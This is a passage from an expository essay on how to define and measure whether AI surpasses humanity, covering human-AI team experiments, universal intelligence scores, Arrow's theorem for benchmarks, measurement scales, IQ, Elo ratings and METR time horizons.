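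They do make a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These people may work in teams and use "simple automated tools", which presumably don't include the AI they are competing with. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, grants that they make good points, for example about the gap between what AI can do and how reliably it does it, but argues that they understate AI's impact.

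### Freezing the tools in 2010

Genewein and colleagues limit their group of experts to the technology and cultural artefacts, such as textbooks, available in 2010, so that people cannot win with the machine's help. They judge that these resources would not be enough for the experts to build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem.

They don't explain why they chose 2010. One reason to choose it is that it falls shortly before 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet showed the potential of deep learning, the method behind today's large models. The experts would still have search engines, as well as chess programs that could already beat the world champion.

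Any date for freezing humanity's technology would be somewhat arbitrary, and the choice can change the result. A pocket calculator easily surpasses people with only the tools of 1600 at multiplication, but it can at best tie with people who have the tools of 2010, because they have calculators too. A freeze at 2025 would give people chatbots. Any claim that AI has surpassed humanity with frozen technology therefore has to include the date of the freeze.

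It is also unclear whether the experts may invent new tools during their ten years. Research groups routinely write software and build instruments, so forbidding this would severely handicap them. If it is allowed, 2010 is only their starting point, and the definition depends on their failing to build a superintelligence by 2020. That is a safe assumption, since the whole world failed to build one in that time.

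A freeze is hard to carry out because today's experts can't forget what they have learned since 2010. Epoch AI's mathematics competition used a simpler rule, which allowed the internet but banned generative AI. This rule is also easier to defend, since most contests don't let contestants consult their opponent. Someone still has to decide which programs are too similar to the opponent, but this is probably easier than justifying a particular year.

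### Adding people to the machine

The other fix in *From AGI to ASI* is the "human obsolescence" definition, which tests whether people still add anything to what the system does alone. This resembles Clark and Chalmers's test of taking away the notebook, except that it removes the people. Because people may use the system, nobody has to choose a cutoff date or list banned tools.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) provides a way to state the test exactly. It defines the marginal value of an AI's information as what the AI adds to a decision when the person's information is already available. Swapping the two gives the marginal value of the person's information:

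$$v(H \mid A) = v(A,H) - v(A)$$

Here $v(A,H)$ is the value of deciding with both the AI's and the person's information, and $v(A)$ is the value of deciding with the AI's alone. If the difference is zero, the person's information adds no value.

A person can add something without being better than the AI, as a medical example from the same paper shows. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases, and each raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them examines a patient and raises the alarm, the chance that the patient is ill is about 6.5%. If both examine the patient and both raise the alarm, the chance is about 83%, provided that their errors are independent. If treatment is worthwhile only when the chance is above 50%, an alarm from just one of them would not justify it, but alarms from both would.

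According to *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), an ideal human-AI team, which weighs all its evidence correctly, is strictly more accurate than the AI alone unless the AI's evidence already contains the person's. A machine could therefore be far more accurate than every human being and still do better with human help, as long as the humans had evidence it lacked. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) identifies shared mistakes as the main obstacle to such gains, because partners who are wrong about the same cases can't correct each other.

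Real people weigh evidence badly. The workers studied in *AI-Assisted Classification* gave the AI's advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Assistance raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was more accurate alone than with them. The obsolescence test can therefore mean two things, as an organized group's score can. It can assume the best possible teamwork, where people never make the result worse because they can always stay silent, or it can measure the teamwork people actually manage, where they can make the result worse.

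### Human–engine teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people and programs working in teams. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments admitted people, programs and teams of both, which players called centaurs. In a centaur team, the person and the program analysed the game together and the person chose the move. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a centaur team won every tournament, although programs were already stronger than any person. The players said it was important to know their program's strengths and weaknesses.

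Machines had by then surpassed people at chess under the definition of surpassing an individual, but not under the obsolescence test, because the best teams still included people. Including a person probably no longer gives a team an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor, who generally stress what people can do with AI, concede that a person working with a modern engine can hardly do better than accept its moves. Direct evidence is scarce, however. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, mapped 84 groups of recent chess studies and found that collaboration between people and AI was one of the less explored subjects. They warn that a study may show that AI improves people's play without showing that people improve the AI's.

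Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulations to study how a team can learn which partner to rely on in a given position, and how much chess knowledge that takes. They paired Maia, a program that imitates a strong amateur, with versions of Leela to play against another engine, Stockfish. When Maia and Leela chose different moves, a third program, the manager, picked one. With a win worth one point and a draw half a point, Maia averaged 0.40 points a game alone, and a version of Leela of similar strength averaged 0.35. A manager that had learned from game results whose move to pick raised the average to 0.54. A very strong chess engine did slightly worse as manager, at about 0.50, though it would have averaged 0.94 choosing its own moves. It may have picked moves that only a stronger player could follow up.

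With much stronger versions of Leela, neither kind of manager gained anything from Maia. But an artificial manager that could simulate how both partners and the opponent would continue still found moves where Maia's advice helped. So a much weaker player is sometimes right when the stronger one is wrong, but it becomes very hard to tell when. Nobody can simulate the opponent this way in a real game, so the weaker partner may become useless in practice long before it stops finding moves that the stronger one misses.

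### Experiments with other tasks

Experiments on other tasks have mostly found the same difficulty. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. Teams of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Teams did 0.46 better than the person when the person was the better of the two, and 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better.

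Two of the tasks in their review illustrate this, because the setup was the same and the AI was right 73% of the time in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the human–AI systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision, so the results partly measure how well people judge advice.

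That judgment can fail badly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

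Teams of people and generative AI still do worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to review 420 papers and put the gap at 0.35 standard deviations, though teams did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. The 0.35 figure is much less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included the AI working alone. The review accepted only peer-reviewed experiments, so most of them probably tested models well behind the best of late 2026. Teams tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

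People clearly help in some cases that these averages obscure. In the question-answering experiment of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people could draw on the answers of two AI systems. Alone, the people were much weaker than the AIs and answered slightly more than a third of the questions correctly. Choosing the better AI for each question in hindsight would have gotten three quarters correct, but the teams reached 81.7%. So on at least one question in fifteen, the team was right when neither AI was.

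The form of collaboration may explain some of the difference. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that working with AI improved people's scores by 16 to 24 percentage points, including on questions the AI could not solve alone. The gains on those questions are better evidence that the collaboration itself contributed something, because the average gain is measured against people working alone and doesn't show that they outperformed the AI. In a second set of data, where the AI only gave advice, teams gained nothing on questions the AI got wrong.

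### When people still choose the goals

Goals complicate the obsolescence test. Genewein and colleagues expect people to keep supplying them even to a very powerful system. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect more human work to consist of specifying tasks, since explaining exactly what one wants from a software project is often a large part of the effort.

Most of the experiments can't measure this contribution, because the researchers choose the task and decide what a right answer is before anyone counts correctly identified birds. Outside the laboratory, success often depends on facts about the people a task is for. An architect designing a house needs to know how many bedrooms the family wants. If the family had to stay silent, the design would probably suit them less well, so by a strict reading of the obsolescence test they contribute to the architecture. No machine could make people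 obsolete on such tasks without first learning what they want, however good it was at everything else.

The test could avoid this by letting people state their aims and answer questions about them before the comparison starts. It would then measure whether any further help from people improves the result. The family would still get the house they want but would no longer receive credit for designing it.

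This line is harder to draw in research. A mathematician who proposes a good question sets a goal for others, but finding good questions is also part of doing mathematics. If people choose the question, the comparison tests only who can answer it. A test of whether machines have surpassed people at mathematics as a whole would also have to let the machines look for questions worth asking, and people would have to judge whether the machines had found any.

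## Whether intelligence can be ranked by one score

Even when people agree on who is competing, with which tools and towards which goals, they still need a way to combine results on many tasks into a single ranking. In such a ranking, any two contestants are either level or one is ahead of the other. The ranking must also be transitive, so if A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, then A is ahead of C. Rock, paper and scissors can't be ranked this way, because each beats one of the others and loses to the third.

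Giving every contestant a number meets both conditions automatically. But a number for general intelligence has to combine performance at, say, algebra, nursing and chess, so someone must decide how much each counts.

### A score over every computable task

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known score of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The score of an agent $\pi$ is

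$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Each $\mu$ is an environment, a task that responds to what the agent does. The agent receives an observation and a reward, chooses an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect from the environment, and this total is capped at 1. $E$ contains every such environment that a computer could simulate.

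The remaining term sets the weights. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that reason this way.

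This score depends much more on range than on excellence at one thing. Deep Blue scores very low because chess has a small weight and the machine could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless without a lot of human help.

Under these weights, developing a vaccine would count for almost nothing, because it would take an enormous number of bits to describe. Most of the score would come from tasks so simple that humanity and a good machine would probably both do them almost perfectly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes defining intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. No program can compute $K$ for every environment, which also makes the definition hard to turn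 into a test, as Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

### Fitting humanity into the formula

The formula applies to an agent with one stream of observations and one stream of actions. A person pressing keys fits that description, but humanity has eight billion streams of each. The agent being scored would be the people together with a procedure for combining their answers, as in the match against Carlsen.

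Almost any procedure can combine several agents into one. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, forms a team from two agents by following one if the first observation is an even number and the other if it is odd. The team is a well-defined agent, though the rule makes poor use of two minds. Humanity would have a different score for every such rule.

The formula also counts turns rather than hours, so if humanity debated every move for a year, it would score the same as a machine that made identical moves in one second each.

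### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on its language, which is set by the reference machine that runs it. Changing the machine changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, so Legg and Hutter thought the choice made little difference. But each extra bit in $K$ halves a weight, so a 100-bit change can alter a weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how strongly the choice of weights can affect an agent's score. For example, an environment could give the maximum reward forever after one particular first action and nothing after any other. One can choose the weights so that this environment has 99.9% of the total. An agent that happens to start with the right action then scores above 0.999, however badly it does elsewhere, and every other agent scores below 0.001. If humanity and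 a machine would start with different actions, the choice of weights can therefore put either one far ahead.

Leike and Hutter also proved that an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on a given reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

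These reference machines are contrived, and the obvious remedy is to require a natural one. Markus Müller tried to define one in 2010, but his method had no solution. One could instead require that some standard machine be able to imitate the chosen machine with a short program, but then the result depends on the choice of standard. Scores based on ordinary programming languages would probably all place humanity above a thermostat, but there is much less reason to expect them to agree when the two things compared are close in intelligence.

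Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, describe their own use of the score as "not literal". They suggest one could limit the tasks to those of current or future human interest. This would exclude most of the contrived environments, but someone would still have to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts.

### Why *g* gives humanity no score

Psychologists have a more familiar candidate for a single number, the general factor of intelligence, or *g*. Arthur Jensen, whom *Universal Intelligence* quotes, described intelligence as "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". In the simplest model, person $i$'s score on test $j$ is

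$$x_{ij} = m_j + \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

$m_j$ is the average score on the test, $g_i$ is how far the person is above or below average on the general factor, and $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test score depends on that factor. The last term covers everything else that affects the score, such as practice at that test. Psychologists estimate the model from the correlations between tests, so they need many people whose scores differ.

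Correlations between test scores require more than one case, so humanity taken as a single case has no *g*. If everyone's score on every test doubled overnight, humanity could do far more, but the correlations and each person's relative standing would stay the same. The general factor describes how people differ from one another, so it can't be added up over a population as a quantity of ability.

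Giving humanity the same tests as a person and placing it on the scale for individuals would be informative only if its abilities were correlated in the way a person's are. Someone who can multiply eight-digit numbers in their head is probably good at other mental work too, but a calculator can do the same and is good at nothing else. Humanity, with its dictionaries, would get a perfect score on a vocabulary test, but we couldn't infer from that how quickly it could make a decision. The group factor that Woolley and her colleagues found doesn't solve this problem, because it describes differences between groups and there is only one humanity.

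### The objection that intelligence has many dimensions

Some critics think the search for a single score is misguided. Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence is not a single dimension, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". Evans and colleagues likewise call intelligence "high-dimensional and relational". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues in more detail that any reduction of general intelligence to one linear quantity is arbitrary, and predicts that AI will combine superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make.

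Intelligence surely has many dimensions, but Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow. Hedden and Nebel point out in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* that democracy also has many dimensions, including elections, voter turnout, civil liberties and independent courts. There may be no answer to whether a country with high turnout and weak courts is more democratic than one with low turnout and strong courts. But a country that does worse in every respect is clearly less democratic. A comparison can have clear cases like this even if it is vague. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) argue in *Multidimensional Adjectives* that many overall comparisons are vague because there are often several acceptable ways to combine the dimensions of a multidimensional concept.

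The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman" for a different reason. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". Some of these qualities could be tested, at least in part. People can be better or worse at comforting a grieving person or giving moral advice, so a list of tasks that omits these is biased towards machines. But consciousness is not a task, so no performance score could include it. A machine might therefore outperform humanity at everything that can be scored and still not be "more than human" in Vallor's sense.

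### When weights change the result

Suppose that humanity and two machines each take a test in mathematics and a test in negotiation, with scores out of 100.

| | Mathematics | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 70 | 80 |
| Machine A | 90 | 50 |
| Machine B | 90 | 85 |

If the tests count equally, humanity averages 75 and Machine A averages 70. If mathematics counts for 70% of the total, Machine A gets 78 and humanity gets 73. With a weight of $w$ on mathematics, Machine A is ahead when

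$$90w + 50(1-w) > 70w + 80(1-w)$$

which is true when $w$ is greater than 0.6.

Machine B dominates humanity, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on some. No choice of weights puts humanity ahead, so nobody has to decide how many points in negotiation are worth one point in mathematics.

Rough agreement about weights can be enough to settle a comparison even without dominance. If everyone thinks mathematics should count for between 20% and 50% of the score, humanity is ahead of Machine A on every acceptable weighting. If people accept anything between 50% and 70%, the comparison is vague.

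Dominance is hard to achieve, however. The machine in the earlier exam example had a higher average than every specialist but dominated none of them, because each was better in their own subject. Dominance becomes even harder as the list of tasks grows. If a machine has an independent 99% chance of beating humanity at each of 1,000 tasks, the chance that it wins all of them is about 0.004%.

Across all computable tasks, no agent dominates another by doing at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Leike and Hutter proved this by constructing, for any agent that is supposedly dominated, a task on which it does better. The task leads both agents to the point where they first act differently. It then gives rewards forever after if the agent makes the supposedly worse agent's choice, and nothing if it makes any other. Even an agent that does nothing is the best at some task of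 this kind.

Dominance is therefore useful only for a limited list of tasks, or if one allows exceptions. Genewein and colleagues allow them by requiring a superintelligence to be better at "virtually all" tasks. But counting exceptions requires deciding what counts as one task, and that decision again assigns weights. Someone who divides nursing into fifty tasks and leaves mathematics as one gives nursing fifty times the weight of mathematics.

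### The chess player who could not be ranked

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mocks the objection that intelligence has too many dimensions to rank in his story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, an amateur chess player in a small town, gives himself a 40% chance of beating a visiting International Master. He says no single number could summarize his play because different players are better at different tactics. He concludes that nobody in the "top tier" is really better than anyone else there. He loses badly and blames luck, then proposes that he and the master play as a team to make up for each other's weaknesses.

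A neighbour, Tessa, answers that a chess rating doesn't require a number inside anyone's head. Ratings work because results are mostly transitive. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will probably beat C. She imagines an arrow for every possible position, pointing towards whichever of two players would probably find the better move. If 90% of the arrows point towards one player, that player will usually win. She adds that Humman's kind of argument would prove that a person can't be smarter than a squirrel.

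Tessa is right that two chess players can be ranked even if each is stronger in some positions. When one player is better in nearly all of them, only very lopsided weights could reverse the ranking. But the weighting is easy in chess because Tessa weights each position by how likely it is to arise when the two people play. No similar fact determines how much theorem-proving should count against nursing. The results may also be much more mixed between humanity and a machine than between two chess players, especially if AI is as uneven as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts.

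### Tests as voters

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to treat each test as a voter that ranks the contestants. This runs into a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. He proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any pattern of votes and always produces a complete, transitive ranking.
- If every voter puts A above B, so does the final ranking.
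- No single voter always gets their way.
- The order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on where they put C.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty in a widely used set of tests for language models. It compared three older models on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and brevity.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
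| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Majority voting therefore produces a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Gordienko and colleagues found circles of this kind in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Ranking models by their average position avoids circular rankings but violates Arrow's last condition. On world history questions, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 in a field of fifteen models. When the researchers added Llama 2 as a sixteenth model, Claude 3 Opus fell below GPT-3.5, although the results of those two models had not changed. They found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

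Humanity can be compared with a single machine by counting the tasks each side wins. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when there are three or more candidates. It becomes relevant once the ranking includes several machines, or several versions of humanity, such as the best individual and an organized group. If candidates were ranked by their average position across tasks, humanity could fall behind one company's machine because another company had released a new one.

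The theorem also assumes that tests provide only rankings. If the sizes of leads on different tests can be compared, a weighted average gives a consistent order, and adding a contestant doesn't change the order of the others. But this requires a common scale for the tests as well as weights.

Arrow's conditions conflict only because the rule has to work for every possible pattern of results. Majority voting works well if the tests mostly agree. Gordienko and colleagues proved that it gives a consistent ranking whenever no two tests disagree about more than one pair of models. In their data, combining three measures of accuracy always gave a consistent ranking, while combining one measure of accuracy with speed and brevity did so 81% of the time.

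Alexander investigated what happens when infinitely many environments vote on which of two agents is more intelligent. Fair voting rules exist in theory, but nobody can write one down. Under such rules, a team that follows one of its two members in each environment, however it chooses between them, ranks exactly level with one of them. This happens because the environments divide into those where the team acts like one member and those where it acts like the other, and one of the two sets always decides the vote. On the Legg–Hutter score, however, a team that usually followed the right member for the task could beat both. Whether a group surpasses its best member can therefore depend on the measure as well as on the group.

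### Efficiency relative to humanity

Yudkowsky has also proposed a criterion that needs neither a score nor weights. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on a website about AI alignment, defines it in two parts. A system is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict the direction of its errors. If the system estimates a quantity $X$ as $a$, your own best estimate after hearing its answer should be the same:

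$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{you}}[X \mid a] = a$$

A system is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can't think of a better plan for achieving its goals than the one it chooses. It is simply "efficient" if humanity as a whole, including its institutions, can't find a predictable error in its estimates or improve on its plans in any domain.

An efficient system can still be wrong. Even a superintelligence couldn't give the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But people shouldn't expect its estimate to be 10% too low because it failed to account for how light hydrogen is, since the system should already have considered any correction they can think of. As Arbital states, this assumes that the system can learn any model of the world that people can.

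Being efficient relative to someone requires a larger gap than just being better than them. A slightly stronger chess player will usually beat you but will still make some blunders you can recognize. When Magnus Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, an ordinary player should assume they have missed something. Carlsen is efficient relative to that player, but not relative to the chess engine Stockfish.

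The main example outside games is the stock market. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes an imaginary uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he loves Super Mario. The people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too. If they hadn't, the first fund to learn about the game would have bought shares until the price rose. Because prices already reflect what traders know, very few people can reliably predict large short-term changes in them.

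The market is an imperfect example even of epistemic efficiency. The supplement mentions friends of its authors who made money by predicting how COVID lockdowns would affect share prices. Markets are also not an example of instrumental efficiency, because a price is an estimate and not a plan. Arbital points out that nobody knows how to pay a market to design a nuclear power plant and be confident that no engineer could suggest a better design. And because traders are people, the market shows only that a collective can be efficient relative to most of its members, not that anything is efficient relative to humanity.

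Testing a machine against this criterion would require accounting for luck. If eight billion people guessed at random whether each of the machine's next 20 estimates would be too high or too low, about 7,600 of them would be right every time. A tester would therefore have to check whether the most successful critics could repeat their success. The critics and the machine would also need the same evidence, because a person could otherwise correct the machine just by knowing something it didn't, such as how many coins were in their own pocket. With those precautions, the test would be close to the human obsolescence test, because both measure whether people can improve on what the machine does alone.

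Efficiency in every domain is as demanding a standard as dominance, because a single predictable kind of error rules it out. A commenter on the Arbital article objected that a system's economic value and danger don't change much when it becomes better than people in every way. Someone conceded in reply that people often assume more efficiency than their arguments need, but defended the idea for single domains, such as chess. Applying the criterion one domain at a time gives a list of the domains where people can no longer correct a machine, without anyone having to decide how much each domain counts.

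## What measurement scales allow us to say

A list of domains where people can no longer correct a machine shows that the machine is ahead, but not by how much. People often go further and call a machine ten times smarter than a person, which involves multiplication, or smarter than everyone combined, which seems to involve addition. Not all numbers can be meaningfully multiplied or added. Finishing places in a race can't, because the runner who comes second hasn't necessarily taken twice as long as the winner.

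### Four kinds of scale

In a 1946 article, the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens sorted scales into four types that differ in how much the numbers can be changed and still describe the same facts.

| Scale | Example | Permitted changes | What one can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any new set of distinct labels | These two are different |
| Ordinal | Places in a race | Anything that keeps the order | This one is ahead |
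| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | This gap is twice that one |
| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive number | This is twice as long |

A statement about measurements is meaningful if no permitted change of scale, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, affects whether it is true. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, applies this test to the claim that yesterday was some number of times as warm as today. If yesterday was 20°C and today is 10°C, the first number is twice the second, but in Fahrenheit the temperatures are 68 and 50, so the ratio changes with the scale. Comparisons between temperature differences pass the test, since a rise of 20 degrees Celsius is twice a rise of 10, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

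The representational theory of measurement explains what justifies using a scale. According to IEEE's *Measurement Theory*, Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes developed it in the 1950s, and it requires numbers to preserve the relations among the things measured. For example, a longer rod must get a larger number. We can add lengths because we can lay rods end to end, and if two rods laid this way are as long as a third, their numbers must add up to the third rod's number.

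A better method of measurement can also move a property to a more informative scale. The Mohs test only shows which minerals scratch which others, so it only ranks them by hardness. Later methods put hardness on ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Even if we can only rank intelligence today, someone may find a way to measure it more precisely.

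### "Ten times smarter" and "smarter than everyone combined"

Calling something "ten times smarter" requires a ratio scale, and nobody has one for general intelligence. Some narrower abilities can be measured on one. A machine that answers 1,000 questions an hour is ten times as fast as a person who answers 100, because a count of answers has a true zero. But this compares only speed, and the person's answers may be better.

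To say that something is "smarter than everyone combined", we need a way to combine minds, as we combine lengths by laying rods end to end. This is easy for total capacity, because we can pool everyone's answers and count them. But the ability of an organized group is seldom the sum of its members' abilities. For example, two chess players rated 1500 don't play like a 3000-rated player when they work together.

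We can compare a machine with a team by giving both the same task and seeing which does better. This requires only an order, not addition. Musk's claim about humanity collectively can therefore be meaningful without a unit of intelligence, if "collectively" means people working together. Ngo's (t,n)-AGI also needs only an order on each task.

Averaging across tasks requires more. Suppose that humanity answers 95% of arithmetic questions and 75% of law questions correctly, while a machine answers 99.9% and 60%. Humanity is ahead on average, by 85% to about 80%. But going from 95% to 99.9% also means making one fiftieth as many mistakes, which a gain of 4.9 points hardly reflects. One could instead use the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

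$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale humanity scores 2.94 and 1.10, averaging 2.02, and the machine scores 6.91 and 0.41, averaging 3.66, so the machine is now ahead. Both methods weight the two tests equally and give the same winner on each. The averages in the formulas for the best individual and the best at each task are therefore meaningful only if there is a good reason to prefer one way of scoring.

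### Why IQ scores don't add up

IQ looks like a quantity but reports a rank. The publisher of an IQ test gives it to a norming sample, often a couple of thousand people, and works out what share of them each score beats. The publisher then converts that rank into a position on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

$$\mathrm{IQ} = 100 + 15z$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations above or below average that corresponds to the rank. An IQ of 130 means that a person did better than about 97.7% of people of the same age, not that the person is 30% more intelligent than average.

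Adding IQ scores together produces a meaningless number. The world's eight billion people would have a combined IQ of about 800 billion, but only because psychologists set the average at 100. If they had set it at 0, as statisticians usually do for standardized scores, the total would be about 0.

The highest scorer in a sample of 2,000 people will typically be about 3.4 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to an IQ of about 151. The sample contains no evidence about anyone higher, so higher scores depend on assuming that the bell curve continues. If it does, the highest scorer among eight billion people has an IQ of about 196. An IQ of 300 would belong to about one person in $10^{40}$, so it can't describe anyone's rank among humans, and saying that a machine has an IQ of 1,000 means only that it is very clever.

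### Ratings from results

Chess ratings don't depend on a bell curve of abilities. The physicist Arpad Elo designed the usual system, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score in a game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A player who leads by 400 points expects $1/(1+10^{-1})$, or about 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes by

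$$K(S-E)$$

where $S$ is the actual score and $K$ sets how fast ratings move. If $K$ is 10, the 400-point favourite gains 0.9 points for winning and gives up 9.1 for losing.

Only differences between chess ratings matter, so the chess federation could add 1,000 points to everyone's rating without changing a single prediction. A player rated 2800 therefore isn't twice as good as one rated 1400. We can say that a player with a 400-point lead expects to score ten times as much as their opponent, but this ratio depends on the contest as well as the players, and a longer contest makes the stronger side look further ahead. For example, a player with a 200-point lead expects to score 0.76 in a single game. If there were no draws, the same player would win about 96% of best-of-nine matches, which corresponds to a lead of about 540 points.

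Elo also requires that players be connected through games. Suppose the players on an island play only one another. Adding 500 points to all their ratings would not change any prediction about their games, so the results don't show whether the island's champion is better than the mainland's. Comparing the two groups' ratings is a guess until they play each other or both play some third group.

The rating system can rate a crowd as easily as a person, because it uses only results and doesn't add up the members' abilities. But the crowd has to play games to get a rating. The 2025 World team's one draw with Carlsen suggests a rating equal to his, but one game is very weak evidence. A single loss, such as the 1999 team's to Kasparov, is consistent with any rating below the winner's, so it sets no lower limit.

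### People and questions on one scale

Item response theory, which testing agencies use to score many school and admissions exams, treats each question somewhat like a chess opponent. A hard question "beats" most people and an easy one beats few. In the version that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, apply to AI, system $j$ solves task $i$ with probability $p_{ij}$, where

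$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\theta_i$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the system's ability, $\theta_i$ is the task's difficulty, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. If $\beta$ is 1, a system whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%.

Because the method gives each question its own difficulty, it can compare people who took different exams, if enough shared questions or test-takers link the exams. We can't compare percentage scores this way, since 60% on a hard exam may be better than 90% on an easy one.

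This is still an interval scale at best. Nguyen and Fithian note that stretching or shifting all the difficulties doesn't change the fit to the data, so the statistician chooses where to put zero. The scale also can't place a contestant who gets everything right, because any sufficiently high ability fits that result equally well. A test that a machine completes perfectly therefore can't measure how far ahead the machine is.

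Epoch AI uses item response theory to combine many AI benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has no unit defined outside those benchmarks, so its numbers are hard to interpret. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organization's standard for employees, including the two that lead the index. Leading the index means a model is ahead of other models, which may not be enough for a given job.

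### Rating tasks by how long they take people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures models in a familiar unit, human time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

To find a task's length, METR hires professionals, typically for about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, but know as little about the particular project as a new employee would. The model then makes several attempts at each task. METR fits a curve in which success falls as human time $t$ rises:

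$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

The model succeeds half the time when the right-hand side is zero, so its horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that a model solves every two-hour task half the time. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, another third on none, and the rest on some.

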